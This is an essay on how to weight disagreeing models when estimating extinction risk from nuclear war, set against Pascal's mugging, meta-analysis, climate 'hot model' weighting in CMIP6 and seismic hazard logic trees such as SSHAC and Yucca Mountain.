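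For example, humanity might have a 1 in 2 chance of dying out in the first century, 1 in 3 in the second if it survives the first, 1 in 4 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving *N* centuries is then 1/(*N* + 1), so the chance of lasting 99 centuries is only 1%. But the expected number of centuries humanity survives is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, a sum that grows without limit. Anyone who thinks the expected number is finite must think the chance of survival falls faster than 1/(*N* + 1).

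Weight doesn't have to fall much faster than predicted risk rises. In the list of tenfold steps, *a* = 1.1 is enough to keep the expected value finite, and each model then contributes 79% as much as the previous one. Grilo assumed a far steeper fall when he argued that reducing near-term extinction risk hardly changes the probability of astronomically valuable futures. He supposed that the change in probability might be proportional to e^(−*v*), where *v* is the number of lives in the future. At his estimate of the expected number of lives, 1.40 × 10⁵², *v* times e^(−*v*) is 10 to the power of −6.08 × 10⁵¹. Chappell objected that this was again only one model, and that even 99% confidence in it wouldn't make the overall expected value low.

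### Risk stops at 1

A probability can't exceed 1, so an overall probability is always finite. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky observed that adding up the predictions of ever more complicated hypotheses works well for ordinary probabilities, because no hypothesis can predict a probability above 1. Problems arise only when the stakes can grow without limit.

For the eleven models above, equal weights are therefore as consistent as steeply falling ones. The ceiling *p*/*q* implies low weights only if we already know that the overall probability is tiny, and Grilo and his critics disagree about whether it is.

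Because probabilities can't exceed 1, Grilo is also protected from a real Pascal's mugging, in which the stranger can respond to the victim's doubts by raising the offer. Someone defending a higher-risk model can't keep raising the predicted risk in the same way. If Grilo gives the model a weight of one in a trillion, it can add no more than 10⁻¹² to his overall probability of extinction, even if it predicts certain extinction. To raise his estimate substantially, his critics have to show that the model deserves more weight.

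Chappell's rule works better for risk than for stakes in another respect. A commenter called TFD pointed out under Thorstad's post that a large positive term doesn't guarantee a large expected value, because other terms might be negative. For example, the possibility of a god who punishes believers could offset the possibility of one who rewards them. An estimate of extinction risk has no negative terms, because no model can predict a negative probability. A far-fetched theory of why humanity is safe can take weight away from a far-fetched theory of danger, but it can't cancel what that theory adds to the overall risk estimate.

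Penalising huge futures doesn't help to decide between Grilo's estimate and Ord's, because it reduces the number of lives at stake equally for both.

Hanson's argument doesn't favour the lower risk either. It implies that any given person is unlikely to have enormous influence, but somebody who thinks a nuclear war might kill everyone is only claiming to be one of 8 billion potential victims. If anything, penalising hypotheses that predict many future people favours those that predict few, including those in which humanity dies out soon.

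The probabilities in the war dispute are also large by the standards of Pascal's mugging. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or try to prevent them. Thorstad's post quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, who give the example of the risk of dying while cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles. Nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. Grilo's power-law curve, with a weight of only 1 in 111, contributes a risk of about one in a million every year.

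Some thinkers would ignore probabilities below a threshold, but they disagree widely about where to set it. Thorstad lists the Marquis de Condorcet's threshold of around 10⁻⁵, Émile Borel's of 10⁻⁶ and Bradley Monton's of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Grilo's yearly figure exceeds only Monton's. The yearly figure he derived from Ord, 5 × 10⁻⁶, also exceeds Borel's, and the equivalent figure for a century, about 5 × 10⁻⁴, exceeds all three. A threshold can't settle the dispute when the result depends on whether someone measures risk per year or per century.

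### Children and gravity

Another of Grilo's arguments against Chappell doesn't depend on unlimited stakes. He thought people usually give each model at least a tenth of an equal share, which is easily enough for the high-stakes models to dominate. He complained that a book comparing the welfare of different species gives three models weights of 30%, 10% and 60%, with apparently only one line of explanation.

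To show what can go wrong, he imagined asking seven-year-olds what power of distance the force of gravity is proportional to. The correct answer is −2, so the force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Suppose 60% of the children choose −2, 20% choose −20 and 20% choose −200. Their average answer is −45.2. Even if each wrong exponent gets only 3.33% of the weight, a tenth of an equal one-third share, the average is about −9.2, still far from −2.

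Part of the problem is that Grilo averaged the exponents. To predict a force, one should average the forces that the models predict. When the distance doubles, the three exponents imply that the force falls to 1/4, to about one millionth and to practically nothing. With the children's weights, the mean is 0.15, which is 40% too low but not absurd. When the distance halves, the exponents imply that the force grows by a factor of 4, about a million and 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The mean is then 3 × 10⁵⁹, almost all of it from the children who chose −200.

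A probability of extinction can't exceed 1, but a wrong model given too much weight can still raise a very low estimate by a factor of billions. Grilo is therefore right that careless weights can badly distort the estimate.

However, physicists reject an exponent of −200 because it conflicts with observations, not because it is far from the other answers. They reject −2.1 for the same reason, though it is much closer to the truth. If the exponent were −2.1, the point at which a planet on a nearly circular orbit comes closest to the Sun would shift by about 19 degrees with every orbit, and astronomers would have noticed. Nobody has comparable observations of how all-out nuclear wars end.

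Grilo concluded that the children have no idea which exponent is right or how to weight the possibilities. If people know as little about extinction from war, they should distrust both a mean dominated by the riskiest models and an estimate of 5.93 × 10⁻¹².

### Weighting by precision

Grilo also appealed to *meta-analysis*, in which researchers combine the results of several studies of the same question. They commonly weight each result by 1 divided by its variance, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance if they repeated the study. Grilo noted that larger effects tend to have larger variances and so usually get less weight.

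This could produce weights as steep as those in the last two rows of the table. When researchers estimate a rate by counting rare events in samples of equal size, the variance is roughly proportional to the rate, which means *a* = 1. If the typical error is a fixed percentage of the result, the variance is proportional to its square, which means *a* = 2.

But the first of these rules would mislead the engineer with the old dam. Suppose she has two registers of dams built to the same design, each covering 1,000 dam-years. One lists a single failure and the other lists nine, so the estimated rates are 0.1% and 0.9% a year. The second estimate has about nine times the variance, so the first gets 90% of the weight and the combined rate is 0.18%. Together, though, the registers contain 10 failures in 2,000 dam-years, a rate of 0.5% a year.

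The result is almost three times too low because the register that happened to record few failures looks more precise. If it had recorded none, its estimated variance would be zero, so it would get all the weight. The engineer would then conclude that such dams never fail, despite the nine failures in the other register. For rare events, statisticians therefore often use other methods, such as adding up the counts.

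Weighting by variance gives a small effect more weight than a large one only when researchers have measured it more precisely. A large effect from a trial with 10,000 patients would normally get more weight than a small effect from a trial with 50. Grilo fitted all his war curves to the same 20 years of data, so none is based on a larger sample. He could calculate how precisely those data determine each curve's parameters, but this wouldn't tell him which type of curve is right.

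When studies disagree by more than chance can explain, meta-analysts typically assume that the true effects differ and add an estimate of the spread between studies to every study's variance. This makes the weights more equal. Doing this with the war curves, whose results range from 0 to 2.95% a year, would bring the combined estimate closer to the plain arithmetic mean that Grilo rejects.

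## How do climate science and earthquake engineering weight disagreeing models?

Climate scientists and earthquake engineers also have to combine models that disagree, and both groups have argued about whether to give a model less weight because of its result. Unlike people who estimate extinction risks, they can often check parts of their models against measurements.

### Climate models that run hot

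*Climate sensitivity* is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed doubled. Research groups estimate it with computer models of the atmosphere, oceans and ice, and run the same experiments so they can compare results. The sixth round of this comparison is called CMIP6.

Several CMIP6 models warm much more than earlier ones. According to Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022), 18% of CMIP6 models have a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27% exceed the most sensitive model of the previous round. Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) mentions two proposed causes: cloud changes add more to the warming in the new models, and some models treat aerosols (fine particles in the air) differently.

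In *Climate simulations*, a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues called this the "hot model" problem. Climate scientists had usually given every model equal weight, an approach called "model democracy". This worked well enough while the models' spread of climate sensitivities roughly matched other evidence. The CMIP6 spread no longer matched, and a plain average of the models gave too much warming. Hausfather and colleagues warned that findings that climate change will be "worse than we thought" often come from the hot models.

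The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, had already dealt with the problem in its Sixth Assessment Report. Skeptical Science reports that the IPCC's best estimate of sensitivity was 3 °C, with a 66% range of 2.5 °C to 4 °C and a 90% range of 2 °C to 5 °C. If the remaining 10% is split evenly between the two ends, the chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C is about 5%. Counting every model equally would have put that chance at 18%, so matching the IPCC's range means cutting the weight of the hottest models by roughly three quarters.

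To project future warming, the IPCC averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the CMIP6 models by how well they matched past temperatures. It then combined that average with a simpler model set to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. Carbon Brief puts the projected warming by 2100 at 0.2 °C to 0.7 °C below the unweighted average of the CMIP6 models, depending on future emissions.

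These projections cover only the global average temperature, so someone who studies floods in one region still has to use the CMIP6 models directly. Hausfather and colleagues offered a shortcut, which is to keep only the models with a *transient climate response* between 1.4 °C and 2.2 °C, the IPCC's 66% range. The transient climate response is how much a model has warmed when carbon dioxide, rising 1% a year, has doubled, which takes about 70 years. This filter removes 40% of the models and nearly reproduces the IPCC's projections.

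The shortcut weights a model entirely by its prediction, giving full weight to a model with a response of 2.2 °C and none to one with a response of 2.3 °C. This isn't circular, because the IPCC didn't get its range from the middle of the CMIP6 results. The engineer uses the register of dams in a similar way.

### Weighting by performance and independence

A more gradual method comes from Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*. One of them, Reto Knutti, had helped to develop earlier versions. They gave each of 33 CMIP6 models a weight proportional to

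e^(−(*D*/σ_D)²) / (1 + the sum of e^(−(*S*/σ_S)²) over all the other models)

*D* is the distance between the model's simulation of the past climate and the observed climate, so the numerator is larger for more accurate models. *S* is the distance between the model and another model, so the denominator is larger for models that closely resemble others, which lowers their weight. If two models are identical, *S* is 0 for that pair and each adds 1 to the other's denominator. If all the other models are very different, each of the two gets half the weight it would get without its duplicate.

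This matters because climate research groups share ideas and computer code. To test the method, Brunner and colleagues added a second copy of a model called MIROC6, which is unlike the others. The original lost almost half its weight, and the other models were unaffected. When they copied a model that shares components with several others, it lost about 20% of its weight, and some related models lost weight too.

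Grilo's list of war curves has the same problem. Under a rule like Brunner's, very similar curves would largely share their weight.

Brunner and colleagues mention that some other climate researchers do the opposite, giving more weight to models close to the group's average because they take agreement as a sign of robustness. This is a precedent for Grilo's rule about distance from the median. Both approaches have the same weakness, because models that share code can also share mistakes.

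To measure *D*, the researchers compared each model with observations from 1980 to 2014. Half of the score came from the warming trend, and the other half from the geographical pattern and year-to-year variability of temperature and air pressure. The trend is the best guide to future warming, but it is noisy. When researchers run one model several times from slightly different starting conditions, the trends vary about as much as they do between different models. A model can therefore match the observed trend by luck, and including the other measures reduces that risk.

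The constant σ_D determines how quickly a model's weight falls with distance. A model at a distance of σ_D keeps 37% of the weight that a perfect match would get. At twice that distance it keeps 1.8%, and at three times about 0.01%. A researcher who wanted to eliminate the hot models could do so by choosing a small enough σ_D.

Brunner and colleagues chose this setting with a *perfect model test*. They treated one model as the real world, weighted the others by how well they matched that model's past, and checked whether its future fell inside the central 80% of the weighted projections. They repeated this with each model in turn and picked the strictest setting at which the future fell inside that range 80% of the time.

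They then tested the method by using 27 models from the previous round as stand-ins for the real world. Weighting typically improved the projections by 12% to 22% on a standard score for probabilistic forecasts. In about 15% of cases it made them worse, by up to about 25%. In the worst case for the high-emissions scenario, the stand-in model's past suggested relatively little warming, but that model later warmed more than the unweighted average.

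With real observations, the method lowered projected end-of-century warming (relative to the 1995 to 2014 average) from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C under very high emissions, with a 66% range of 3.1 °C to 4.6 °C. Under low emissions, it lowered the projection by 0.1 °C, to 1 °C. The best model got a weight of about 0.13, four times an equal share, and each of the three worst got about 0.001.

Every model with a transient response above 2.5 °C got less than an equal share of the weight, and four of the five lowest-ranked models were in this group. The fifth ranked so low because it matched the past badly. The models above 2.5 °C lost weight for the same reason, and the formula didn't use their high projections.

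### Was the evidence independent of the models?

Thermometer and satellite records are independent of the models' projections, but modellers also use observations to adjust their models. A model can then match the record partly because its builders adjusted it to, and counting the match in its favour uses some of the evidence twice. A mismatch is more informative, because if a model warms too fast over a past period, its builders failed to fix the error even though they could consult the observations.

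Other evidence depends less on the models. Carbon Brief describes a 2020 review led by Steven Sherwood that combined temperature records, traces of ancient climates and studies of physical processes. The review put climate sensitivity between 2.6 °C and 4.1 °C with 66% confidence. The hot models that researchers tested against the last ice age also had trouble simulating it, and there were no thermometer readings from that period that researchers could have adjusted the models to match.

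The IPCC used past temperatures to weight the models, and the climate sensitivity estimates it used also draw partly on past temperatures. Agreement between the weighted models and those estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two relied on separate records.

Even so, climate scientists are in a much better position than Grilo. The world has already warmed by more than 1 °C, so a projection of 4 °C extends the measured warming by a factor of less than four. Grilo had to extend the death toll from the worst year in his first war study by a factor of about 330 to reach extinction. Climate models also disagree far less than the war curves do. If researchers give a hot model five times too much weight, projected warming might be wrong by a few tenths of a degree, whereas the same mistake with one war curve can change an extinction estimate by orders of magnitude.

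### What a screen leaves out

Some climate scientists opposed dropping the hot models, including Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) in a letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models*. A December 2024 study led by Ranjini Swaminathan found no clear correlation between how fast a model warms and some important drivers of regional climate, as reported in the Met Office's *Impact studies should include high-sensitivity climate models*. Dropping hot models could therefore mean ignoring serious and realistic outcomes for a particular region.

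Hausfather and colleagues accept part of this. They give the example of drought in south-western North America, where models disagree widely for reasons that have little to do with their sensitivity. They also think high-sensitivity models are well suited to studying unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, and suggest using one set of models for likely warming and a hotter set for those outcomes.

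The effect of excluding a model depends on what the estimate is for. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the world warms by 3 °C and a 5% chance that it warms by 6 °C. Ignoring the second possibility lowers expected warming only slightly, from 3.15 °C to 3 °C. But if 6 °C would do a hundred times as much damage as 3 °C, ignoring it lowers expected damage by 83%. A screen that works well for estimating average warming can therefore exclude most of the risk that matters to someone worried about catastrophe.

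Researchers can also keep all the models by comparing them at a given level of warming. They look at each model at the point when it reaches, say, 3 °C, whether in 2060 or 2100, and record the rainfall and heatwaves it simulates. They estimate separately how likely the world is to reach 3 °C, and when. This lets them use a hot model's simulation of a warmer world without relying on its doubtful timing. Clare and Grilo divided the power law's result in a similar way when they asked how likely a war that had already killed a tenth of humanity was to go on to kill everyone.

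### Logic trees

Engineers who design a nuclear plant need to know how often the ground beneath it will shake harder than a given level. They combine a model of where and how often earthquakes happen with a model of how strongly each one shakes the site. Experts disagree about both. Since the 1980s, engineers have represented these disagreements with a *logic tree*, in which each fork is a choice between models and each branch has a weight. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the weight of that combination of models.

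In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva use a small tree for two Italian cities, Cosenza and Bologna. The tree combines five models of earthquake rates with three of ground shaking, which makes 15 paths. Each path gives a yearly frequency for every level of shaking. The weighted arithmetic mean of the 15 frequencies at each level is called the *mean hazard*, and it corresponds to the overall probability in the dispute about war.

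A made-up tree with two paths shows how the mean behaves. Model A, with 95% of the weight, predicts that shaking exceeds 0.5 g (half the acceleration of gravity) once in 10,000 years, and that the frequency falls tenfold with each further 0.25 g. Model B, with the other 5%, predicts that shaking exceeds 0.5 g once in 1,000 years, and that the frequency falls tenfold with each further 0.5 g.

| Shaking | Yearly frequency under A | Yearly frequency under B | Mean hazard | Share of the mean from B |
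|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 g | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 34% |
| 1 g | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 84% |
| 1.5 g | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 98% |
| 2 g | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.8% |

The weights are the same in every row. At 0.5 g, an engineer who ignored model B would underestimate the risk only slightly. At 2 g, nearly all of the mean comes from B, and the median, which follows A, is 500 times lower than the mean.

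### The mean or a percentile

In 2005, earthquake engineers argued about which summary of the tree to use. According to Marzocchi and colleagues, Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer described the hazard with percentiles of the tree's results, while Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell, Gabriel Toro and Roger Musson held that "the mean hazard is the hazard". Musson's paper was titled *Against fractiles* (2005); "fractiles" is another word for percentiles.

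An engineer who designs to the 84th percentile can tell a regulator that, by the experts' weights, there is at least an 84% chance that the true hazard is no higher than the design assumes. But in the made-up tree, every percentile below the 95th is model A's estimate and every percentile above it is model B's. At 2 g, moving from the 94th percentile to the 96th multiplies the hazard by 10,000. The percentiles below the 95th would stay the same even if B predicted shaking that strong every year.

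Marzocchi and colleagues favor the percentiles and explain why with coins. Tim has two biased coins that land heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If somebody picks Tim or Tom at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, the long-run frequency of heads is 54%. But an earthquake site is like a single unknown coin tossed again and again. That coin's long-run frequency of heads is one of the five listed, none of which is 54%.

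This is right about the long run, but 54% is still the fair price for a bet on the next toss. Similarly, the fair price of one year's insurance on the house that Smith may have wired depends only on the average risk. A regulator responsible for twenty plants that all rely on the same uncertain earthquake model has good reason to look at the percentiles as well, because an error in the model would affect all twenty.

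According to the US National Academies, a weakness of percentiles is that they differ greatly depending on whether analysts represent what they don't know about a region as random earthquakes or as faults whose positions are uncertain. The mean hazard comes out about the same either way. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a fault under the site produces severe shaking once in 100 years, and a 90% chance that there is no such fault. The mean is 1 in 1,000 a year and the median is zero. If she instead represents the same knowledge as a random event with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, the mean stays the same but the median rises to 1 in 1,000.

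Another objection to the mean is that the weights may not be probabilities. For them to be probabilities, exactly one branch must be correct, but nobody believes that any earthquake model is exactly true. Musson (2012) answers in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment* that this is a problem only for people who think a branch represents a model as true. Others in the field interpret a weight as the probability that a model is the one engineers should use.

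*The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008) also expresses doubt that branches meet the requirement, and suggests that engineers might do better to average the shaking instead of the frequency. They would choose a frequency, find the shaking each model predicts at that frequency, and take the weighted mean. For a frequency of 10⁻⁸ a year, models A and B predict 1.5 g and 3 g, and the weighted mean is about 1.58 g. But the mean frequency of exceeding 1.58 g is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ a year, 36 times the target, so the engineer would have to design for 2.35 g to meet it. At a more ordinary target of 10⁻⁴ a year, the same method gives a mean frequency only about 20% above the target.

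### Yucca Mountain

Regulations for the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada covered events with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. This meant working with frequencies as low as 10⁻⁸ per year, which most buildings never require. *Probabilistic seismic hazard analyses for ground motions and fault displacement* (2001) presents the study of the site, in which six teams of three experts assessed the sources of earthquakes. The study was thought to be the largest analysis of ground shaking ever done.

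The US Geological Survey's *Extreme ground motions and Yucca Mountain* recounts that the agency's scientists first noticed the problem of extreme ground motions when analysts extended the 1998 results to 10⁻⁸ a year. Both the mean and the upper percentiles reached levels of shaking that were probably physically impossible. One cause was that the models used lognormal distributions with no upper limit, so there was always some chance of even the most violent shaking. The other was that experts were very uncertain about the shaking from large earthquakes close to the site.

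A workshop report, USGS (2006), examines these results together with similar ones from PEGASOS, a study for nuclear plants in Switzerland. Participants considered two ways to constrain the tail. There may be a physical limit on shaking, because rock can transmit only so much force before it breaks. The site may also preserve evidence of "unexceeded ground motions", which are levels of shaking that would have left traces geologists don't find.

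Evidence of this kind can justify an extremely low weight. Suppose geologists show that a rock formation near the site has stood for ten million years without experiencing shaking of 2 g. Under Model B, such shaking occurs on average once in a million years, so the probability of none in ten million years is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Under Model A, it occurs on average once in ten billion years, and the same probability is 99.9%. Bayes' rule lowers Model B's weight from 5% to about 1 in 420,000, and the mean hazard at 2 g falls from 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻¹⁰.

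Here B loses almost all its weight because of what it predicts, as Grilo says a model should. But that result requires a ten-million-year record of the event the models disagree about, while Grilo has 199 years of mostly non-nuclear wars.

### When experts set the weights

An expert who has seen the final hazard might be tempted to adjust a weight until the result looks reasonable. In the made-up tree, lowering B's weight from 5% to 0.5% cuts the hazard at 2 g by a factor of ten, and few people could confidently say that 5% was right and 0.5% wrong. A company that has to pay for a stronger building would prefer the lower weight.

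In the 1980s, two major studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States produced very different results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other organisations then sponsored a committee to work out how such studies should use experts. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, set out its procedure, known as SSHAC after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, which came out in 2018, describes the more demanding kind of study as follows:

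1. At a first workshop, specialists present the available data. The project's leaders may already have run exploratory calculations to find out which questions affect the hazard most.
2. At a second workshop, supporters of rival models defend them and discuss how well the data support each one.
3. The project team builds a preliminary logic tree and gives each branch a weight.
4. Analysts calculate the hazard and show the team which branches affect it most. The team discusses the results at a third workshop.
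5. The team revises the tree and the weights, and documents its reasons.

The experts set weights before they see the results of their own logic tree, and may change them afterwards. The guidelines say the team "should not become anchored" on the preliminary model and should feel free to revise it. Large revisions may require another round of feedback. A separate review panel follows the work, questions the models' technical basis and comments in writing after each workshop.

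In this procedure, the team uses the calculated hazard to decide where to spend its remaining time, mainly on the choices that most affect the result. The team is supposed to judge how credible each model is given the data. If a branch with a weight of 5% supplies 99.8% of the hazard, the experts should examine that branch much more closely. They may find a mistake that justifies lowering its weight, such as a distribution with no upper limit, or they may find that the branch deserves more than 5%.

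### The war curves under these rules

Grilo had good reason to look closely at the single curve that raised his mean by eight orders of magnitude. Under the SSHAC procedure, though, he couldn't cut its weight to nearly zero just because it changed the mean so much. He would have to write down what was wrong with the curve, and reviewers could then ask how much that lowers its estimate.

Grilo could also use the perfect model test. He would assume the power law is true, use it to simulate 199 years of wars, fit the other curves to the deadliest tenth of those years, and compare the median of their extinction risk estimates with the power law's extinction risk. Repeating this thousands of times, and with each of the other curves assumed true in turn, would show how often the median falls far below the risk under the curve assumed to be true. Brunner and colleagues used this kind of test to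 limit how heavily they penalised models. Grilo has not tested his use of the median in a comparable way.

The weights in the climate work are far higher than 1 in 1.9 billion, the largest weight the power law can have under Grilo's median. Brunner's worst models got less than one twentieth of an equal share, and one twentieth would be about 1 in 2,200 on Grilo's list of curves. Even model B kept a weight of 1 in 420,000 after ten million years of undisturbed rock.
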